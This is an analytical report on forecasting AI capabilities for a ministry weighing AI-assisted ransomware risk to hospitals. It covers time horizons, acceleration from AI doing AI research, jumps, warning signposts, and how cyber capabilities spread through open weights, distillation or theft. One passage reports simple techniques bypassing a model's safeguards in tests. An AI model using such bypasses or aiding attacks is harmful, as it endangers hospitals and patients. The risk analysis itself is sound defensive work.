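The time horizons of individual models are also hard to estimate. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. By March the uncertainty had grown. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly every task in the suite, so too few hard tasks remained to measure its ability well.

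METR responded in November with a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by the journalist Faisal (2026), reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, within January's range of 107 to 161. The update therefore supports the faster of METR's earlier estimates, but it isn't clear evidence that progress has sped up again since January. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the length of the new horizons is less certain than a single figure makes it look.

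Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design AI tests for its researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, since METR rated Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar" and those of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But verbal grades like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

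A ransomware attack includes some tasks that are easy to score and some that are hard to score. Breaking into a server is easy to score, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. It is much harder to score a decision about which hospital is likely to pay, or how hard to push in a negotiation. The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore evidence about the break-in but provides little evidence about the negotiation.

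### The trend is steadier than the level

All of these figures depend on how long people take to do each task, and METR treats those times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to see what happens if the times are wrong.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. METR excludes people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Allowing for those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

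If a typical expert needed only half as long as METR's engineers for every task, every model's horizon would be half as large as METR reported. The doubling time would stay the same, because it depends only on the ratios between models' horizons, and halving every horizon leaves those ratios unchanged.

This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such a bias by giving its harder tasks to stronger engineers, though the public data could not settle whether it did. Strong engineers finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the newest models would look less capable than they are. Suppose the four-minute tasks have the right times but the 16-hour tasks should count as 32 hours. Growth from four minutes to 16 hours is 7.9 doublings, and the correction adds one more, which would make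 the doubling time over the same years 11% shorter.

Guessed times could cause the same trouble, and they are most common among long tasks. If experts consistently guess too high for long tasks, true progress is slower than the chart shows. The 10% result is good evidence that random errors and a uniform bias have little effect on the trend, but it doesn't rule out a bias that applies only to long tasks.

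### Task lengths in real work

The author and investor Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary of the figures, the real work tasks that agents finish with 80% success are about 9 minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, whereas real work is messy.

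One step in Naam's comparison is weak because the horizons he criticises were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR had not measured them. Naam reports receiving the complaint that this index may not be the ideal measure. The result also depends on which models he compares. Comparing the same models gives ratios of 33 and 41, while extrapolating for the most capable models in existence on 1 September gives 133 and 177.

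OpenAI's own reports nevertheless support Naam on the main point. In September the company wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the same report shows that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Naam's two main sources are OpenAI's follow-up report, also called *Research acceleration* (November 2026), and Google's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on those in METR's original suite.

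The size of the gap is less certain, because it depends on the success rate. If agents at OpenAI complete 46% of tasks of around three hours, their 50% horizon is a little under three hours. A working week is roughly 15 times as long, which is a large gap but less than half the 33-fold gap Naam finds at an 80% success rate.

The best reply to Naam starts from another of his objections, which is that some real tasks are impossible. However good the agent is, it can't succeed if a file is missing, the instructions are wrong or the researcher's idea doesn't work. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. If, for illustration, 15% of real tasks of every length were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, with no change in the model's skill, the 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes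 to less than 5, and the 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour and a half.

Impossible tasks on that scale would explain a gap of about 5.5-fold at 80% success. That leaves a factor of six unexplained, so Naam is probably right that much of the gap is real.

His claim about growth matters more for a forecast, but the evidence for it is weaker. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% grew far more slowly than extrapolated. That is only four months, and the tasks may also have changed, since OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer work than before. If people hand over harder three-hour tasks as soon as agents can manage the easy ones, success on three-hour tasks will rise slowly even if the agents are improving quickly. The September figures also involve some judgement, because OpenAI used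 an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones.

Evidence from people working with AI is more favourable. Epoch AI examined contributions to OpenAI's Codex software and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated the hours, and nobody knows how much of the work was the contributor's own. The evidence is still relevant to criminals who use AI agents, because they are also people working with AI. A skilled attacker can correct an agent that goes wrong, as OpenAI's researchers do, but the novices in the ministry's first premise probably can't, so their results should be closer to what an agent can do alone.

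### From a rate to a date

Once the analyst has chosen a present horizon, a target and a doubling time, the time until a model reaches the target is:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present)

Suppose, for illustration, that the ministry's experts judge that a complete break-in to the test network would take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work, and that the best models now have a horizon of 16 hours on hacking tasks. The horizon must grow tenfold, which is 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10). This takes 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 23 months at the 7 months per doubling that METR originally reported.

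A model that can do the whole job alone should be able to guide a novice through it. The ministry's first premise therefore comes true in December 2027 at the faster rate, just in time for the deadline, but not until November 2028 at the slower rate, eleven months too late.

The estimate of the present level may also be wrong. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date by 4.3 months at the faster rate and 8.4 months at the slower one. The table shows the lead time in months for three rates, including METR's January estimate of a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months).

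| Doubling time | Present horizon really 37 hours | 16 hours, as assumed | Really 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 4.3 months | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 7 months | 15 | 23 | 32 |

Every lead time in the table is shorter than 36 months, so every rate considered implies that such a model will exist before the end of 2029. The choice of rate still matters because the ministry wants to know how many attacks to expect, and attackers could have the capability for between 4 and 28 months of the period, depending on the rate.

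The analyst can avoid part of the level error. The formula uses only the ratio of target to present, so a bias that raises or lowers both by the same factor cancels out. If METR's engineers are slow and the ministry asks similar engineers how long the break-in would take, their slowness doesn't affect the date. The bias doesn't cancel if the two numbers come from people who work at different speeds, for example if the analyst compares METR's horizons with an estimate from a security tester who has worked on hospital networks for years. Random error doesn't cancel either. The top of the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, which shifts the date by almost nine months even at the faster rate.

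By the same formula, if the tasks agents can complete in real work stayed 33 times shorter than the extrapolated benchmarks suggest, real work would lag by five doublings, which is 18 months at the faster growth rate and 35 at the slower one. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, agents would reach 160 hours in 33 months at the faster rate and in more than five years at the slower one. So even someone who accepts Naam's low starting point can't rule out the capability within 36 months unless they also assume slower growth.

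### Which rate to use

The measure should match the scenario. METR's time horizon is a reasonable guide to the technical part of an attack, where success is easy to check. Horizons measured on hacking tasks would be better still, since the rate for general software work may not carry over. The ministry should use real-work figures when it asks whether hospitals can hand their defences to AI agents, because hospital networks involve a lot of old equipment, missing documentation and unclear instructions. Nobody has a credible doubling time for the parts of an attack that depend on judgement. The analyst can assume that AI will improve at those parts, but should not use a doubling time from coding.

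The analysis should also use at least two rates throughout, and the ministry's could use doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months. Seven months is well outside METR's range for models released since 2023, so the recent evidence favours the faster rate for work that a computer can score. The slower rate allows for the possibility that hacking lags behind other software work or that growth falls back to its older trend. Neither rate allows for a further speed-up, which is a serious possibility if AI is already accelerating AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November assessment in which METR concluded that this was happening at Anthropic.

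A model fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and it tends to fail the same ones each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A gang that fails to get into one hospital's systems may therefore gain little by running the same model against them again, but it can try other hospitals, so a 50% success rate is enough. A hospital that relies on an agent to restore its patient records needs a much higher success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for later models, 80% success on any given task will come about 9 months after 50% success at the faster rate of growth, and about 17 months after at the slower one.

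## Deciding whether to allow for acceleration and sudden jumps

With both of its doubling times, 3.6 and 7 months, the ministry assumes that the rate of progress stays constant until the end of 2029. That could be wrong in two ways, which people often confuse. Progress could accelerate, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, most plausibly because AI systems do more of the AI research. Or capability could jump, rising a long way without a matching increase in computing power and research effort.

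Acceleration and sudden jumps could each happen without the other. If a developer's AI agents did ten years' worth of ordinary research in one year, and its models improved in small steps throughout, capability would rise unusually fast that year but smoothly when plotted against research effort. Alternatively, after years of slow progress, a laboratory might stumble on a method that makes a modest training run perform like one a thousand times larger. That would be a jump, even if AI had contributed nothing to the discovery.

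Google DeepMind's safety plan allows for acceleration but assumes there will be no large jumps. Shah and colleagues put no limit on how fast capabilities could grow in calendar time, as long as capabilities don't leap ahead of computing power and research effort. If a single step led from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. The plan therefore needs the assumption, but that doesn't make it true. As evidence for it, they point to AI progress so far, which does not look so discontinuous.

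### When AI does the research

The case for acceleration draws on economists' models of growth. A common one describes how research improves a technology:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

- **A** is the level of the technology. For AI software it can stand for efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work.
- **dA/dt** is how fast A rises over time t. Dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate.
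- **I** is the research effort at that moment.
- **θ** is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- **β** reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.
- **λ** reflects how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. Below 1 it gives less, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.

While people do the research, steady growth in A takes more and more effort, because A^(−β) shrinks as A rises. In the long run, A grows r = λ/β times as fast as I.

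If AI supplies the research effort and computing power is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. I is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = kA^(λ−β)

Here k combines the constants. Each improvement adds researchers but also makes the next idea harder to find, and r indicates which effect is stronger. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and stays exponential if r equals 1.

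With β = 1, r equals λ, and each doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before. At λ = 0.83 this factor is 1.125, so each doubling takes 12.5% longer than the last. At λ = 1.2 it is 0.87, so each takes 13% less time. The table shows the effect for an illustrative first doubling of six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
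| 0.83 | 12.5% longer | 108 months | 27-fold |
| 1 | the same | 60 months | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 35 months | about 1,800-fold |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 46 months, when the equation gives an infinite A. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then, and it doesn't indicate when. An analyst can use it to help judge whether growth would speed up at first, but not to date an "intelligence explosion".

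Measuring r for AI research is difficult because nobody has a long record of both effort and results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If that estimate is right, chess software written by AI would improve ever more slowly, because r is below 1. But 1 is only 1.1 standard errors above the estimate, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1. Chess may also be a poor guide to AI, since testing a change to a chess program takes little compute, while testing an idea for a large AI model often takes a lot.

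The most important thing the model leaves out is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips won't get ten times as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for this by assuming that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. On that assumption, finding better algorithms three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, and she estimates that doubling the overall pace would take four to nine times the labour at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, once researchers have used up the easier ideas. In the simple equation, by contrast, ten times the effort at λ = 0.83 would immediately make growth 6.8 times as fast.

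Other omissions make the model too slow. It leaves out that developers keep buying chips and that AI might help design better ones. It also starts from a world in which AI does all the research, but the period in which AI does some of it matters most to a three-year analysis.

When AI first adds to human effort, progress can accelerate even if r is below 1, because I rises faster than hiring alone could have raised it. If r is 0.83, the boost eventually fades, but that could take years. A speed-up in 2026 is therefore not evidence that r exceeds 1, and progress over 36 months could still be very fast with an r of 0.83.

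### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that such a boost has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, was at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not test the unreleased models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them.

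The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic staff got access to them. It found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR settled on "around twice", but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

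The data might also contain a one-off step. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it came about five months early. Mowshowitz observes that the unreleased models rule out a single step with no other change in pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for one. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before still fits the points quite well. If that is what happened, 1.63 would be a better figure than 1.9 for a forecast, because a one-off step doesn't repeat.

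Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as the arrival of a new type of model. Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

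Figures on staff productivity are weak evidence for this guess. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Cotra notes that her estimate of a tenfold gain in research labour is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally, but people are bad at estimating such gains. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

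Readers can't check the most important parts of METR's case. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

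An analyst should therefore give METR's findings different weights. The 1.9 comes from scores that METR could plot, and outsiders such as dprkay have already reanalysed them. The 80% and the finding that no bottleneck was holding Anthropic back are expert guesses. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) connect the bottleneck finding to METR's worry that the acceleration could compound. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires the feedback to keep strengthening, and no public evidence shows that it will. METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

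All of this concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the central finding significant but says it's unclear how well it applies to more complex work. For the ministry, the finding is more relevant to break-ins than to ransom negotiations, as are METR's time horizons.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, but its account sounded different by late November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

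The two statements can both be true. In the growth model, effort has to keep rising to hold the rate of progress steady, so AI could be doing a large share of the work without speeding up progress. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, since a company can ship smaller improvements more often. But the head of a laboratory also has commercial reasons to emphasize its momentum. The October finding runs against that interest, which is a reason to give it more weight, though a company that fears regulation might prefer to look slow.

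It is unclear why METR's result for Anthropic differs from Google DeepMind's October finding. Anthropic may be using AI better, or the two assessments may have measured progress differently. An analyst who generalises from either company to the whole industry is making another assumption and should state it.

Researchers disagree about how far the process will go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The result doesn't show that 80% of the field holds this view, because the team invited 182 people and found many of them through papers on self-improvement or personal recommendations.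 The reasons people gave are more useful than the count, though the interviews predate the speed-up that METR measured.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons are among the ten because they multiplied the explosive power available per kilogram. About a third of the trends it examined contained at least one of these large jumps. On average, a trend had roughly one large jump per thousand years.

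At that rate, the chance of a large jump in a given trend over 36 months is about 0.3%. This may be too high, since AI Impacts chose many of its trends because it suspected a jump. It may also be too low, since some of the trends cover centuries in which few people worked on the technology, while AI companies do an enormous amount of research in a year. The rate also counts only jumps of at least a century's worth of progress. That excludes gains of five months' worth, as with Mythos, and gains of two or three years' worth, which would matter a great deal to hospitals.

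AI Impacts also measured jumps relative to progress over time, whereas Shah and colleagues at DeepMind assume there will be no jumps relative to inputs. The steamship *Great Eastern*, another of the ten, was far larger than any earlier ship, but it also took far more iron and money. Similarly, if an AI company spent a hundred times as much on a training run and got a much better model, that would be consistent with DeepMind's assumption. Dprkay's charts treat Mythos as a larger class of model than the Opus models before it, so its high score may not have been a jump in DeepMind's sense either. The historical record supports treating a very large jump as unlikely, but it can't establish that capability follows inputs smoothly.

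There is a more direct dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these leaps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it gets all ten right. If each step succeeds independently 70% of the time, the model completes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises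 sharply. The paper found that giving partial credit often turned a sharp leap into a gradual rise.

Coarse scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models performed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

A ransomware attack on a hospital is all or nothing, because a gang that completes nine steps out of ten does not lock the patient records. Successful attacks could therefore rise suddenly even if every underlying skill improved smoothly, so the argument over whether emergence is "real" matters less to the hospital than it seems. If the skills do improve smoothly, measuring the separate steps offers a chance to see the rise coming. A ministry that measures only how often AI completes whole attacks might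 see 3%, relax, and find the figure at 35% a year later.

### Whether a warning comes in time

Many plans depend on a signpost, an observation chosen in advance that would show that an assumption is failing. A signpost is only useful if there is enough time left after it to act. If capability keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time left is:

warning time = doubling time × number of doublings between the signpost and the danger

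Suppose the ministry needs 12 months to install and test new backups in its hospitals, and that the danger is the 160-hour break-in. It might plan to start when the best models reach a time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks, two doublings short of 160. That gives 14 months' warning if the time horizon doubles every 7 months, which is enough, but only about 7 months' warning if it doubles every 3.6 months. To get 12 months at the faster rate, the ministry would have to start when the best models reach 16 hours, and its experts think they already have, so it would have to start now.

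Acceleration shortens the warning further, but only slightly over so short a distance. If each doubling of the horizon took 13% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, models would go from 16 hours to 160 in about 10 months instead of 12. If each took 12.5% longer than the last, they would need about 14 months. The choice of r therefore barely affects the date of the first dangerous model, but it matters much more for 2029. If doublings keep getting 13% shorter, the equation gives an infinite horizon after 28 months. The ministry's period is 36 months, so the analyst can't use the equation for the last year of it. A sudden doubling of the pace would be more urgent because it would cut the 12 months to six, and even starting at once would be too late.

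These calculations also assume that the ministry learns when somebody passes the signpost. Anthropic had such a threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company treats progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its public risk report in August, according to Brinsa, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

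METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In that time, a company progressing at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take more than seven months.

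A threshold can also be set too high. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company whose threshold is full automation could give no warning during the whole period of acceleration.

Progress that is smooth inside a company can look like a jump from outside. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Some thought such models would be too valuable to share with competitors. If a company improves its models privately for a year and then releases the latest one, the public gets a year's progress at once. The ministry should ask developers for test results on unreleased models, because results on public models could arrive at the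 same time as the danger.

If there is a true jump, even good reporting won't help much. Someone who rejects DeepMind's continuity assumption can't count on the lessons from one generation of models carrying over to the next, and needs protections that work without advance warning. For hospitals, these include backups that attackers can't reach from the network and staff who have practised working on paper. Both are useful at every rate of progress, so the ministry doesn't have to decide how likely a jump is before paying for them. It can postpone measures that depend on knowing what attackers' AI can do, such as tuning software to detect particular kinds of attack. To do so safely, it must track the separate steps of an attack and set its signposts for the 3.6-month rate or faster.

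## Estimating how fast a capability spreads to more actors

The ministry's second premise was that by the end of 2028, criminals will be able to pay less than €5,000 a month to use a model that can guide novices through a break-in and has no safeguard to stop them. The ministry can use growth rates to date the first such model, but that model's developer probably won't want to help criminals. The ministry therefore also needs an assumption about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other actors. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to many other actors.

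### Six routes to a capability

The fastest route is public access to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. Anyone can sign up on the day of release, so the main obstacle for criminals is the developer's safeguards, which vary widely in quality. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic and was judging a competitor, so other techniques might have narrowed the gap. A developer can also restrict who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, because it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs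 that take advantage of software flaws) by itself.

An open-weight release removes these controls permanently, because the developer can't recall the copies. This route depends mostly on the developer's decision to publish. Zhipu, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Money also matters, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as a question of economics more than ability.

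People who download a model still have to run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, so most criminals would have to rent computers to run it. Falling costs remove this obstacle over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

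The price of a fixed capability can fall much faster than that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. The price fell from $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

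The drops are 2.5-fold and 45-fold. At the rate of the larger drop, prices would fall about 9,000-fold in a year, but one unusually cheap model is too little evidence for that forecast. The figures suggest that the price limit in the ministry's premise is generous. A full attempt at attacking AISI's simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so $5,000 would pay for more than 100 attempts.

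A developer can also copy a capability through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. The news site The Decoder reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Distillation is limited because the new model learns only from the answers the original gives. If safeguards block questions about advanced hacking, the training data will contain few good answers to them.

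Thieves could skip all this by stealing the weights, which are only files. They could even get a model that its developer never meant to release. Security measures and the size of the files slow theft down, and a state that stole a model would have little reason to share it with ransomware gangs. Since undiscovered thefts leave no public record, an analyst can't measure how often theft happens, and should treat it as a separate scenario instead of adjusting the average lag for it.

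Finally, other developers may find the same capability through their own research, which can happen very quickly among the leaders. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking capability in two models from rival companies, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers with less computing power usually take longer, though better methods help them. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing, according to The Decoder.

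Criminals need only one of these routes to work, so an analyst who estimates a date for each and averages them will get a date that is too late. If three routes each had an independent 30% chance of opening within a year, the chance that at least one opened would be 66%.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Of the routes by which a capability spreads, open-weight release has the best data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

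Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A published model doesn't improve by itself, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Release-day figures therefore understate the usual lag, and a forecast should use the lag averaged over time.

Epoch AI calculated the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass with a slightly lower score than the closed model. Requiring a higher score adds two months to the lag.

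Others have measured narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare time horizons. AISI based its estimate for hacking on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry gives another estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

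| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Time horizon | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
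| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap between results on public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. A hospital's network is more like a private benchmark, since no developer has tuned a model to it. The ministry could reasonably use seven months as its central estimate and repeat the analysis with four and ten months.

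An estimate should not assume that the lag between closed and open models will keep shrinking or growing. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to one index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. The forecast was partly a joke, and Doubleword warned that a single benchmark doesn't give a complete picture. When that date came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla's figures could lead to the same mistake. They show time horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and if both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

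At the ministry's faster growth rate, the model would first appear in December 2027 and, with a seven-month lag, have an open-weight equivalent by July 2028. At the slower rate, it would appear in November 2028 and have an equivalent by June 2029. The second premise therefore holds only at the faster rate. Changing the lag to four or ten months doesn't alter this result, so the ministry would learn more from a better estimate of the growth rate than of the lag.

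### Why the lag differs by capability

A model can be close to the frontier in general but far behind it at hacking. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much larger gap in hacking. On a set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models averaged 20 exploits that would let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 produced none. In a 32-step attack on the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

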